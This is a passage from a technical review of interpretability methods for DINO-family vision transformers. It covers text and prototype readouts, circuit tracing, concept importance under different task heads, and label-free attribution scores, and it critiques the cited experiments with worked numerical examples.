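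Because the small network acts only on the text, its nonlinearity does not complicate the scoring of components. A linear map did nearly as well. On one dataset, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 85.1% with the linear map and 87.1% with the network. Mapping DINOv2's patches towards CLIP's text instead gave 84.6% on that dataset, but only 20.4% on street scenes, where mapping the text gave 36.6%. The original DINO reached 27.3% on the first dataset, so its patch tokens evidently match CLIP's text much less well than DINOv2's do, although this result gives little information about its CLS token.

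Barsellotti and colleagues also score each attention head against text. For each head in the last layer, they average the final patch tokens, weighted by how much the CLS token attends to each one, and compare the average with the prompt. The score is not a direct effect, because it measures the content of the regions the head attends to rather than the head's output.

*DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) introduces dino.txt, which trains its own text encoder from captions to match a frozen DINOv2, rather than using CLIP's. It adds two trainable transformer blocks on top of the frozen model and represents an image by the CLS token concatenated with the mean of the patch tokens. *DINOv3* (2025) applies the same method to the next model in the series, and *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds on the DINOv3 version of dino.txt to segment images.

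The two added blocks make components harder to measure because they put nonlinear steps between DINOv2 and the text score, so contributions no longer simply add up. The blocks are also part of the readout rather than of DINOv2. Jose and colleagues' results suggest that a component study could omit them. Adding the blocks raised accuracy at finding the right image for a caption from 35.1% to 42.1%, but left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (79.8% without them and 79.7% with them).

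In a simpler version that matched text to the CLS token alone, DINOv2 reached 78.8% on ImageNet and the original DINO reached 71.3%, so the original's CLS token can also support a text readout. The new text encoder scored 4.2% lower than CLIP's on language tasks, and its vocabulary is still limited to what captions mention, but it was trained to match DINO's embedding directly.

A third approach, *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), builds a shared vocabulary by training one sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. For each image and caption, the autoencoder adds up the three models' scores for every feature and keeps the features with the highest totals, so the same features are available to all three. *SPARC* scored 0.80 on a measure of how well a feature's concepts agree between models, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.22 for the method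 of Thasarathan and colleagues.

Part of that agreement comes from the design, which makes the three models use the same features. This also makes a feature that only DINOv2 represents less likely to be chosen, because it has to reach the top on DINOv2's score alone.

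## DINO circuits traced from class prototypes

Averaging DINO's own embeddings of labelled images also gives it named targets, without using CLIP's space. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DINOv2 in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They wanted to know how a vision transformer recognises an abstract concept such as "angry", which no picture can show directly, and suspected that it does so through concrete things that stand for the concept, such as fire.

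The researchers collected 269,610 icons of 1,355 abstract concepts. Some icons contain only pictures, some are mainly the concept's written name, and some combine the two. From each group, they took 100 concepts with ten icons each and traced circuits in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and the base-sized DINOv2.

### Passing credit backwards

The method replaces every MLP block with a transcoder, a sparse stand-in that learns to produce the block's output from its input. For each token, the transcoder activates at most 1,024 of its 49,152 features. Feature j has an encoder vector e(j), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d(j), which it adds to the residual stream. If z(j) is its activation, the credit it passes directly to a later feature i at the same token is

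credit = z(j) · (d(j) · e(i))

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for one input makes the model linear around that input, so features' contributions add up. Ding and colleagues combine a feature's contributions to later features and to the final score into a measure called MassFlow.

The tracing has to start from a score. For CLIP, this is the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the concept's text embedding. For DINOv2, the researchers built two substitute scores.

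### The two targets

PROTO uses the mean embedding of a class's reference images. With v(x) as DINOv2's embedding of image x,

p(c) = average of v(x) over the reference images of class c

PROTO score = cos(v(x), p(c))

Each concept has about 200 icons. The researchers set ten aside for tracing and kept the rest as references, so no traced icon contributes to its own prototype.

PROJ builds its target from transcoder features that are strongly associated with the class:

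u(c, x) = sum of z(i, x) · d(i) over those features

PROJ score = cos(v(x), u(c, x))

The activations z(i, x) come from the image under study, so the PROJ target changes from image to image.

This makes PROJ partly circular. Suppose three features write the whole embedding in perpendicular directions: flame with length 2, frown with length 3 and black outline with length 6. The embedding is (2, 3, 6). If flame and frown are the features associated with "angry", the target is (2, 3, 0) and the score is 0.515. The dot product in that score is 4 + 9 + 0, so flame and frown get all the credit. Any other pair would have too, if the researchers had associated it with "angry". Researchers therefore can't use the trace to confirm that flame and frown matter for the concept. The circularity should be less complete in DINOv2, because real features overlap and unselected features can receive credit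 by activating the selected ones.

Letting the target change also distorts the measured effect of an intervention. Removing the flame feature leaves the embedding (0, 3, 6) and changes the target to (0, 3, 0), so the score falls by 0.068. If the target had stayed at (2, 3, 0), the score would have fallen by 0.143. Anyone using PROJ to measure an intervention should freeze the target first. They should also trace from random sets of equally active features to see how much credit those sets receive.

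PROTO avoids both problems, but a prototype is a useful target only if it identifies the class. CLIP ranked the right concept first for 74.3% of the icons, and for 72.9% when transcoders replaced all its MLP blocks. Ding and colleagues don't report this accuracy for DINOv2 with either target. They do report that after transcoders replaced DINOv2's MLP blocks, its final embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.968 with the original, so the transcoders imitate the model well.

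### What changed with the target

In CLIP, MassFlow peaked at layers 0–1 and 4–5 and fell sharply after layer 6. Features for visual properties, such as colour and line, had the largest share throughout, but the share of features for objects, abstract ideas and writing grew with depth. Judging by the plots, DINOv2 showed broadly the same pattern with both PROTO and PROJ.

Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern is not specific to CLIP's text target. However, MassFlow may favour early layers whatever the target, because a feature in the first layer can pass credit to eleven later layers, while a feature in the last layer can pass it only to the score. Tracing from a random vector would show how much of the layer profile appears without a meaningful target.

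CLIP and DINOv2 differed more on written words. When an icon contained the concept's name, many of CLIP's paths led from visual features such as "black" and "stroke" to textual ones such as "font". These paths to textual features were much weaker in DINOv2 with both targets. The researchers expected this because DINOv2 was not trained on image-text pairs.

### Does the weak text route belong to DINOv2?

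The comparison changes both the model and the target, and the DINOv2 targets may be poorly suited to written words. About 97% of the icons don't contain the concept's name. Only 3,735 consist mainly of text, so even if all of these belonged to the 100 concepts tested, they would average about 37 of the roughly 200 icons per concept.

If each prototype averages all of a concept's reference icons, as the formula suggests, the prototype for "sell" is mostly an average of pictures. A feature that recognised the written word would be credited only if its output resembled DINOv2's embedding of those pictures. PROJ may have the same weakness, since the reference icons also determine which features are matched to each class.

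Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* because they used image-based targets for every model. They wrote 200 class names, such as "tiger", on 96 background photographs. For each name, they averaged the change in the embedding relative to a control image with scrambled lettering, then subtracted the average over all names. They compared the result with the mean embedding of about 50 photographs of the class, minus the average over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

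| Model | Training | Cosine between word and its class | Right class among the ten closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | Images and captions | 0.237 | 85.5% |
| DINOv2-B | Images only | −0.002 | 1.0% |
| DINOv3-B | Images only | 0.002 | 1.0% |
| DINOv3-H | Images only | 0.234 | 64.5% |

Chance is 0 for the cosine and 1% for the last column. The gap between CLIP and DINOv2 persists when both have the same kind of target, so differences between the models probably explain much of the gap in their circuits. This evidence is indirect, though, because the class names were concrete nouns and the measurements were of final embeddings rather than routes through the network.

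DINOv3-H aligns words with pictures about as well as CLIP-B does, so the lack of captions can't be the whole explanation. Gjølbye and colleagues note that DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, where text may appear beside related objects or other words.

Captions still seem to help vision models read text in images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images with the same architecture, then connected each to a language model. On questions that required reading text, the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%, while their scores on most other tasks were similar.

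Reading a word is also different from linking it to a picture. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO, trained without captions, did particularly well on questions about text and charts. Yet the 1-billion-parameter version showed no alignment between words and classes in Gjølbye and colleagues' tests. Size may explain some of this, but the tests also require different things. A language model can answer a question about a sign if the embedding identifies the letters, whereas a prototype made from pictures detects the word "tiger" only if the word moves the embedding towards pictures of tigers. A weak route from text to such a prototype is therefore not evidence that the model can't read.

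The most direct test would be to trace CLIP from PROTO, using the mean of CLIP's own image embeddings. If its text routes stayed strong, the difference would come from the models, but if they shrank to DINOv2's level, it would come from the text target. A second test would score DINOv2's written icons against a prototype made from pictures and another made from written icons. Text routes that appeared only with the written prototype might reflect letter shapes, so this test should include different fonts and similarly spelled words, such as "bell" for "sell".

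### The missing scale factor

Ding and colleagues compute probabilities with a softmax over raw cosine similarities. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an intervention can reduce the target's lead over a rival by at most 4, from +2 to −2. Any rise in the target's negative log-likelihood (the negative logarithm of its probability) is therefore less than 4, and with 100 classes it is at most 3.93.

The largest average rise they report for CLIP, 3.40, is within the limit, but reaching it with unscaled cosines would require them to change by almost their full range. CLIP's cosines are usually much closer together. If the target leads each of 99 rivals by 0.12, losing that lead raises the negative log-likelihood by only 0.12 without scaling. With CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, the rise is 4.60, and reducing the lead to 0.012 is enough for a rise of 3.40.

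The reported values therefore almost certainly include a scale factor that the printed formula omits, most likely CLIP's own. As with Vi-CD's logit effects, a constant factor doesn't change how features rank in the traces. But the choice of scale would affect a similar experiment on DINOv2, which has no learned scale for comparing images with prototypes. DINO's nearest-neighbour classifier commonly divides cosines by 0.07, which multiplies them by 14.3. With that setting, the same drop in cosine would change the logit a seventh as much as in CLIP.

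### Interventions on CLIP only

The 3.40 comes from an experiment that added random noise to the features on the paths with the most credit. At the strongest noise level, disturbing features with 10% of the MassFlow raised the negative log-likelihood by 1.45, and disturbing features with 90% raised it by 3.40. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit raised it by at most 0.006. However, these features were not matched to the circuit's features by how active they were. Since about 95% of CLIP's transcoder features are inactive on a given icon, most of the randomly chosen ones were probably inactive, which may explain part of the difference.

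A recovery experiment also showed that the CLIP circuits are incomplete. Keeping only the circuit's features did little better than removing everything. Adding the most active 4% of the other features restored 98% of the original logit, but the same addition to a random circuit restored less than 25%.

Ding and colleagues report neither experiment for DINOv2, so its circuits are estimates of credit that no intervention has confirmed for either target. A natural next step would be to repeat the noise experiment with a fixed PROTO target, preferably with random features of similar activity as the control.

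### Choices in scoring against a prototype

A prototype made from few images is noisy. If single images typically lie at a distance of 1 from the true class mean, an average of ten lies about 0.32 from it and an average of 190 about 0.07. With one reference image, the score is only the similarity between two images and needs no class label. Averages of word images are also noisy when made from few images. When Gjølbye and colleagues used four images per word, DINOv3-H placed a word's synonym among its ten nearest neighbours about 2% of the time, compared with 6% when they used 96, though the two figures count the pairs slightly differently.

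More images don't help if a class contains several distinct groups. Icons for "angry" might show red faces, flames or lightning, and their average could lie between the groups without resembling any of them. Longer embeddings also have more influence on a plain mean such as PROTO's. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) avoids this by scaling each embedding to length one before averaging, then scaling the average.

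Centring subtracts the average prototype of all classes:

centred p(c) = p(c) − average of p over all classes

For example, the prototypes (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.990 because both are mostly the shared first coordinate. Subtracting their average, (10, 0.5, 0.5), from each leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. In a set of icons, the shared part might represent black outlines on a white background.

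The shared part can also differ greatly between models. In the vectors that Gjølbye and colleagues computed for written words, it made up 27% of the average squared length in CLIP-B and 93% in the largest DINOv2. Without centring, a comparison of two such models could mostly reflect this difference.

The shared part's credit also depends on how the embedding's length is treated. If the length is held fixed, the components' credits add up to the cosine, and the components that write the shared part can receive most of it. If the gradient also passes through the length, these components lose most of their credit, and all the credits add up to zero because stretching the embedding doesn't change its cosine.

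A contrast between two prototypes scores the image by v · (p(a) − p(b)). The average prototype cancels in the subtraction, so centring does not change this score. As with CLIP's text prompts, the class chosen for comparison affects which features get credit. PROTO and PROJ both trace the score of only one class, so features that several classes share can also get credit.

Nearest-neighbour scoring keeps the reference images separate, which suits classes whose images fall into several groups. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes the standard DINO procedure, which finds the k most similar training images and adds up their weights for each class. At a temperature of 0.07, a neighbour whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher gets 4.2 times the weight. *DINO-KNN* (2026) applies a nearest-neighbour vote to image patches to outline objects of several classes at once.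 When nearest-neighbour scoring is used to measure a component's effect, the intervention can change which images are the nearest neighbours and make the score jump. Keeping the original neighbours fixed avoids this.

Averaging embeddings can also reveal differences that don't show up in nearest-neighbour comparisons. Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether embeddings of written nouns group into six categories, such as animals and food. In the largest DINOv2, 18.1% of a noun's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its category, about the same as in an untrained network (18.3%). But assigning each noun to the category with the nearest mean was correct 27.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the untrained network.

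## DINOv2 under classification, segmentation and depth heads

The text directions and class prototypes used on DINO so far score what the whole image depicts. People also use DINOv2 to outline objects and estimate distances, usually by training a separate linear head for each task on the same frozen features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares which features matter to three such heads. Only the head changes, so the study is close to a controlled test of how the readout affects which features look important.

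### Concepts and task heads

Fel and colleagues used the base-sized DINOv2 with registers, which represents an image by 261 tokens: 256 patches, the CLS token and four registers. With a sparse autoencoder, they approximated each token as a sum of a few "concepts" from a dictionary of 32,000:

x ≈ z(1) · d(1) + z(2) · d(2) + … + z(32,000) · d(32,000)

Here x is the token's state, a vector of 768 numbers. Each concept i has a direction d(i), which is the same for all images, and an activation z(i), which is zero or positive and varies from token to token. About eight of the 32,000 activations are above zero for any one token. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation over 1.4 million ImageNet images.

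Sparse autoencoders often learn different features when retrained on the same data. To make the dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues required every direction in it to be a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 128,000 cluster centres). The dictionary accounts for over 88% of the variance in the tokens.

A linear task head is a linear probe with a weight vector w(j) for each output j, so its score for that output is w(j) · x. A segmentation head has one output per class, as a classification head does, but it scores every patch separately. A depth head can have one output for each range of distances. Substituting the sum of concepts for x splits a score into one term per concept. Averaging that term over tokens and images gives

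importance of concept i for output j = average of z(i) × (d(i) · w(j))

A concept with an average activation of 0.4 and an alignment of 2 with the weight vector has an importance of 0.8. To rank concepts for a whole task, a researcher also has to combine each concept's scores across the task's outputs, and the paper's definition doesn't specify how. The choice can matter, because a concept that raises "rabbit" by 1 and lowers "car" by 1 totals 0 if the researcher adds signed scores and 2 if they add absolute values.

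### What each head recruits

Classification uses a wide range of concepts. The most important ones for a class usually include the object, its parts and an "Elsewhere" concept, which is active everywhere except on the object. For segmentation, all the top 50 concepts are active along contours, such as the edges of limbs, ears or towers.

Fel and colleagues sorted the 100 most important concepts for depth by altering images in five ways and measuring how each concept's activation changed. The concepts formed three groups, all corresponding to cues that people use to judge depth with one eye.

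| Group | Typical pattern | Alterations with the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Converging lines | Warping, filtering that keeps only fine detail |
| Shadows | Soft shading and cast shadows | Local median filtering |
| Local frequency | Abrupt changes in texture or sharpness | Blurring, local median filtering |

Many concepts responded to more than one cue, so the groups overlap.

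### "Elsewhere" detectors

In a photograph of a rabbit, an Elsewhere concept is active on the grass around the rabbit but not on the rabbit. A grass detector would do the same, so Fel and colleagues mapped which parts of the image the concept depends on. They masked random parts of the image and recorded the concept's activation, running the model 8,000 times for each map. Masking the rabbit lowered the activation most, and the concept was no longer active when the rabbit was removed. A heatmap of where the concept is active would therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

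Fel and colleagues interpret these concepts as a learned negation, "not the object, but the object exists". The masking test is good evidence that the concepts depend on the object, but the negation is less certain. Attention spreads information about the class to background patches, which is why Vilas and colleagues could decode the right class from so many of them. The rabbit's own patches may carry the same signal, but stronger concepts for fur and ears could take up the eight or so places the autoencoder allows. The concept's absence over the rabbit would then come from the sparsity limit, not from DINOv2. Measuring the concept's activation before the autoencoder discards the weaker ones would help settle this.

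### Where the head reads

"Elsewhere" concepts can be important to a classifier only if its input includes the tokens where they are active. Fel and colleagues describe a classifier that concatenates the CLS token with the mean of the patch tokens. Suppose a rabbit covers 51 of the 256 patches and three concepts each have an alignment of 1 with the weight vector for "rabbit". The table shows how much each concept adds to the "rabbit" score, depending on which tokens the head uses.

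| Concept and activation | Mean patch | CLS token | One rabbit patch | One background patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur: 4 on rabbit patches | 0.80 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Elsewhere: 1 on the other patches | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Small animal: 3 on the CLS token | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a head that reads the mean of the patch tokens, the Elsewhere concept matters as much as the fur concept, because it is a quarter as active but on four times as many patches. With a head that reads only the CLS token, neither concept has a direct effect, though both may have influenced the CLS token in earlier layers.

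A segmentation head classifies each patch separately, so a high "rabbit" score on the grass would be an error, and training should give the Elsewhere concept little or no positive weight for "rabbit". The classification and segmentation heads may therefore use different concepts partly because they take different tokens as input. Comparing a classification head on the CLS token with one on the mean patch would show how much the choice of input matters.

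The printed importance formula also applies the same weights to every token, but an exact score for this two-part classifier would treat the CLS token and the mean patch separately.

Measurements in *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) suggest that neither DINOv2's CLS token nor its patch tokens are always better for classification. On photographs of 200 bird species, a linear head on the CLS token was 87.9% accurate, compared with 78.1% for a classifier that averaged over patches. On car models, the patch classifier was more accurate, at 92.9% compared with 91.7%. The patch classifier also had a small nonlinear network before the averaging step, so the choice of tokens was not the only difference between the two.

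Zimmermann and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the mean patch and the CLS token, which was 0.44 in the base-sized DINOv2 and 0.02 in the large one. A class direction learned at one position may therefore be useless at the other. The large model's patches still contain information about the class, since the paper's main model uses only patches and reached 86.5% on birds with the large DINOv2, compared with 88.3% with the base version.

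### How separate are the three sets?

Fel and colleagues describe the overlap between the tasks' concepts as often minimal. They show this by colouring a map of the dictionary for each task, not by counting shared concepts. A count would need a baseline, because two random sets of 100 concepts out of 32,000 would share only 0.3 on average. Two tasks that shared ten of their top 100 would overlap 32 times more than chance, but the overlap would still look small. A count would also miss any similarity between tasks that use different concepts with nearly the same direction.

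Classification uses more of the dictionary than segmentation, and segmentation uses more than depth estimation. Fel and colleagues attribute this partly to the higher rank of the classification head, whose weight vectors span more independent directions. If so, the number of concepts used depends partly on the head, and a head for ten classes might use far fewer concepts from the same model.

They also found that the top 100 concepts for a task resemble one another more than random concepts do and lie mostly in a few dimensions, especially for segmentation and depth. They take this as a sign that DINOv2 has specialised subspaces for different tasks. However, selecting concepts by their alignment with the same weights would produce some of this similarity anyway. If 100 otherwise unrelated directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to one weight vector, their average similarity to each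 other is 0.09 instead of 0. A fairer control than random concepts would be the top 100 concepts for a head with random weights and the same number of outputs.

The images can also differ between tasks. Average activation depends on the dataset, so furniture concepts would score higher on photographs of rooms than on ImageNet, even with the same head.

### Is the importance score an intervention?

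For a linear head on the final tokens, the importance score measures a concept's direct effect under zero ablation as well as its alignment with the head, even though it uses only average activations and head weights. Setting z(i) to zero changes output j by −z(i) × (d(i) · w(j)), which averages to minus the importance. Fel and colleagues also cite a proof that, for linear heads, no other score does better on standard tests of faithfulness.

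Under mean ablation, the average change is zero for every concept, because the replacement value is the concept's mean activation. The choice of replacement value matters most for concepts that are always active. For example, a concept with an activation of 4 on a tenth of the tokens and one with an activation of 0.4 on all of them both have an importance of 0.8 if their alignment is 2. Only the first separates some tokens from others, since the second adds 0.8 everywhere and could be replaced by a constant in the head.

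DINOv2 has concepts somewhat like the second. Three of the 32,000 are active throughout the dataset and indicate whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The average of such a concept over all patches should be nearly the same for every image, so it should carry little information about the class. A depth head reads each patch separately, so the "bottom" concept could help it, because the floor near the camera is usually at the bottom of the image.

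The heads also take DINOv2's real tokens as input, and the dictionary leaves up to 12% of the tokens' variance unexplained. If a head relies on the unexplained part, that part's effect is not attributed to any concept. Running the head on the reconstructed tokens would show how much of the task performance the dictionary preserves.

Most importantly, a direct effect covers only the last step. It does not show which attention heads or MLP blocks produced a concept, or how later layers would respond if it were removed. The masking and image-alteration tests don't show this either, because they measure how the concept responds to changes in the image. Testing whether the concept matters to the task requires changing the concept itself and measuring the effect on the prediction.

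### Removing features and keeping the head

Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this kind of test on a base-sized DINOv2. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on activations from layer 11 of 12, and a linear segmentation head on the model's final patch tokens. The average overlap between the head's predicted regions and the true ones was 35.1%, well below the best segmentation systems but enough for the test.

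The researchers selected the patches of a photograph that showed sand and looked up the features most active there. One feature seemed to represent sand, judging by the images that activated it most. They suppressed that feature in every patch, passed the altered activations through the last layer and applied the unchanged head. The predictions for the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", and those for the other patches barely changed.

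Other features gave similar results. Without a "bed" feature, the head labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table". Suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars and also a van, so the feature is broader than its label suggests.

This is a total effect, although only one later layer could respond to the intervention. It confirms that these features influence segmentation, but the evidence is a set of selected pictures, with no success rates or comparison with random features. Stevens and colleagues also used only a segmentation head on DINOv2, so the test doesn't show whether the same features matter for depth.

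In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) intervened on the features fed to a frozen depth head. They trained a linear head with 256 outputs on features from four layers of the large DINOv2, joined into vectors of 4,096 numbers. The predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 91.6% of pixels. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that a weight matrix responds to most strongly, and either kept only the top k directions in the features or removed them.

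Keeping 64 or more directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy. Removing the top directions, or keeping random ones instead, reduced accuracy to below 18%. That drop largely follows from the experiment's design, as it did when Sanghavi removed a depth probe's own direction. The head can respond to at most 256 directions, and 64 random directions out of 4,096 preserve only about 1.6% of any given direction's squared length. The experiment shows that this head needs few directions, but not that DINOv2 stores depth only in those directions. Training a new head on the features left after removing the top directions could test that.

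In the same paper, Zhou, Zou and colleagues trained linear heads for three tasks on each layer of the large DINOv2, using the same photographs of rooms for every task. The heads predicted surface orientation most accurately from layer 18, depth from layer 21 and segmentation from layer 24, the last layer. The layers after 21 therefore make object categories easier for a linear head to read and depth harder. This comparison measures decoding rather than the effects of ablation, but it suggests that removing a late component could harm one task and help another.

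### One token, two verdicts

Besides the register experiments described earlier, Parodi and colleagues set the CLS token to zero after every layer in small DINO models. The table gives classification accuracy and, for segmentation, the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Model | Classification, before and after | Segmentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without registers | 73.2% → 0.1% | 70.8% → 33.7% |
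| DINOv2 with registers | 67.3% → 0.1% | 71.3% → 70.7% |
| DINOv3 | 62.0% → 0.1% | 78.5% → 78.5% |

In the two models with registers, classification fails without the CLS token, but segmentation barely changes. The classification result is inevitable because the classifier reads the erased token. The segmentation results are more informative because that head reads only patches, as the linear segmentation and depth heads in *DINOv3* do, so erasing the CLS token can affect it only through attention in earlier layers. As with the registers, however, zeroing the CLS token may exaggerate the large drop in the model without registers.

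Some findings hold across tasks. When Parodi and colleagues swapped registers between images, DINOv2's segmentation score fell only from 71.3% to 71.2%, and its accuracy at matching patches between two views fell from 69.1% to 68.5%. Classification did not suffer either. The information that registers carry about a particular image therefore seems unimportant for all three tasks.

Even that conclusion applies only to the tasks tested. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts active only on registers, including some for lighting, motion blur and lens effects. These would not help much in naming or outlining an object, but a head trained to detect blurred photographs might depend on them, particularly if it read the registers directly.

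### What "matters in DINOv2" leaves out

For a classifier trained with labels, "this component matters" means by default that the component affects the class prediction. DINOv2 users add their own output heads, so the same claim could be about classification, segmentation or depth. It becomes testable once it specifies the task, the layer and tokens that the head reads, and the intervention. For example, zeroing the CLS token throughout a small DINOv2 with registers lowers segmentation overlap by less than one point but destroys classification from that token.

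Even with all of this fixed, two heads for the same task can differ. Zhou, Zou and colleagues trained depth heads from three random starting points and compared the directions the heads used. On DINOv2, the similarity was above 0.93 when they compared up to 16 of the strongest directions, but low when they compared 64 or more. Importance scores computed from head weights therefore vary too, and a concept with a modest score for depth might lose that score under an equally accurate head. As with repeated Vi-CD searches, the variation between heads for one task is the baseline for judging differences between tasks.

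## Scoring effects without labels: embedding similarity and the pretraining loss

A label-free metric compares embeddings, so it doesn't require choosing a task head. The simplest one measures the similarity between the original embedding and the one after an intervention, but its gradient is zero in the clean run, where attribution patching often starts.

### Four label-free scores

Researchers developed the four scores below to find which pixels or regions of an image shape its embedding, and did not use them to rank heads or neurons. Let z₀ be the embedding of the original image and z the embedding after some change.

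Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, used cosine similarity:

score = (z · z₀) / (|z| |z₀|)

RELAX covered each image with 3,000 random masks and measured how similar each masked image's embedding was to the original's. To score a pixel, it multiplied each similarity by how visible the pixel was under that mask, then averaged the results. A pixel therefore scores highly if the embedding tends to stay close to the original when that pixel is visible. The main test measured how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on a labelled object. For three ResNet-50 encoders, it did so in 68% to 73% of images from one dataset, compared with 60% to 67% for the best gradient method. The gradient methods were a weak baseline because they averaged over all the embedding's coordinates, which is an arbitrary direction. In a small user study, 108 of 130 votes went to RELAX or to a version that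 leaves out uncertain pixels.

Wickstrøm and colleagues state that 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with 99% probability, but their formula gives 0.03 for that many masks. An error of 0.01 would require about 26,500. A follow-up, *REPEAT* (2024), derives a bound that requires fewer masks.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, used the inner product z · z₀ instead. With attribution methods that divide a score completely among the pixels, the pixel scores add up to |z₀|², apart from a constant. To test the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value, which moved the embedding significantly farther than replacing random pixels did. They also compared encoders trained on handwritten digits for four tasks, and found correlations of only 0.31 to 0.44 between their pixel scores.

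Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, compared the image with two sets of other images:

score = average cosine to a corpus − average cosine to a contrasting set

The corpus might be photographs of dogs, and the contrasting set might be random photographs. Choosing a corpus by class requires labels, as a class prototype does, but an unlabelled image can also serve as the corpus. The main test blurred pixels in order of importance (deletion) or revealed them in that order (insertion), and tracked the probability that a linear classifier gave to the corpus's class. The table shows the average probability for SimCLR, a model trained without labels on ImageNet, when the image belonged to the same class as the corpus.

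| Score used to rank pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.396 | 0.160 |
| Similarity to the image minus similarity to random images | 0.424 | 0.141 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.394 | 0.166 |
| Similarity to the corpus minus similarity to random images | 0.456 | 0.126 |
| None (random order) | 0.269 | 0.268 |

The corpus didn't help by itself, but subtracting the similarity to random images improved both versions. The test favours the corpus scores because it measures the probability of the corpus's own class. The method in the second row doesn't have that advantage and ranks the pixels without labels, but it still beats plain similarity.

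The most recent of the four scores is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) traced this score back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among a network's activations layer by layer while keeping the total the same.

The main tests of HiLRP used class logits. On five transformers that reduce resolution in stages, an earlier propagation method failed to preserve the total attribution, which fell to zero in four models and more than tripled in the fifth. HiLRP kept 13% to 77% of the total at the pixels. The earlier method's highest-scoring pixel still lay on the object in 80% to 98% of images, so a localisation test like RELAX's can miss a badly broken attribution.

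The evidence for the two-view score itself is weaker. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to 30 images and six ViT-B models with different pretraining, and concluded that the training objective, not the architecture, determines which evidence a model uses. Because all six models belonged to the same architecture family, the experiment could show that the objective matters, but not that it matters more than the architecture.

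### From pixels to components

All four scores depend only on final embeddings, so they work the same way whether a researcher hides part of the image or ablates an attention head. Takatsuki and colleagues had already used cosine similarity to the original embedding to measure the effect of removing heads from a CLIP encoder.

The inner product also gives a simple measure of direct effects. With the final normalisation held fixed, the components' contributions add up to z₀, so their inner products with z₀ add up to |z₀|². In the opening example, the contributions A = (2, 0, 0), B = (1, 4, 0) and C = (0, 0, 6) add up to (3, 4, 6). Their inner products with this sum are 6, 19 and 36, for a total of 61. C accounts for 59% of the total, although it is orthogonal to both the dog vector and the cat vector.

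RELAX's random masking could also be adapted to attention heads. A researcher could ablate random sets of heads and score each head by the average similarity over the runs that kept it. This would capture some of the redundancy that removing heads one at a time misses, but 3,000 runs per image is far more than the 144 needed to remove each head of a ViT-B once.

The localisation tests and user studies don't carry over, since people know where the dog is in a photograph but not which heads should matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar's test still works, because a researcher can ablate the highest-scoring components together and check that the embedding moves farther than it does when random components are ablated. This test shows that the scores predict movement of the embedding, but it doesn't show that the movement matters.

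### Why the gradient vanishes

Attribution patching depends on the metric's gradient. For cosine similarity to z₀, the gradient with respect to the embedding is

gradient = (û₀ − cos · û) / |z|

where û and û₀ are z and z₀ scaled to length one, and cos is the similarity between them. In the clean run, z equals z₀, so û = û₀, cos = 1 and the gradient is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient at every earlier activation is this vector multiplied by the derivatives of the layers in between, so it is zero as well. Attribution patching therefore gives every component an effect of exactly zero, even if patching it would change the embedding completely.

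The gradient is also zero in the clean run for any other smooth score that reaches its maximum or minimum there. The squared distance |z − z₀|² has gradient 2(z − z₀), and the KL divergence from the clean output distribution p₀ to the altered distribution p has gradient p − p₀ with respect to the logits. Both gradients are zero in the clean run, where z = z₀ and p = p₀. The unsquared distance has no gradient there because it has a sharp point. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) identifies the problem for KL divergence in language models and avoids it by using each task's own metric, such as logit difference.

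The inner product z · z₀ avoids the problem because its gradient is always z₀. It has no maximum in the clean run, since stretching the embedding keeps raising the score. But half the squared length of the embedding, ½|z|², also has the gradient z₀ in the clean run. Attribution patching from there gives the same estimates for both scores, so the inner product ranks components by how much they would lengthen or shorten the embedding. Cosine similarity ignores length and depends only on how far the embedding turns. For small changes,

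1 − cos ≈ (sideways movement)² / (2|z₀|²)

where sideways means perpendicular to z₀. The inner product therefore solves the gradient problem by measuring something else.

### A two-dimensional example

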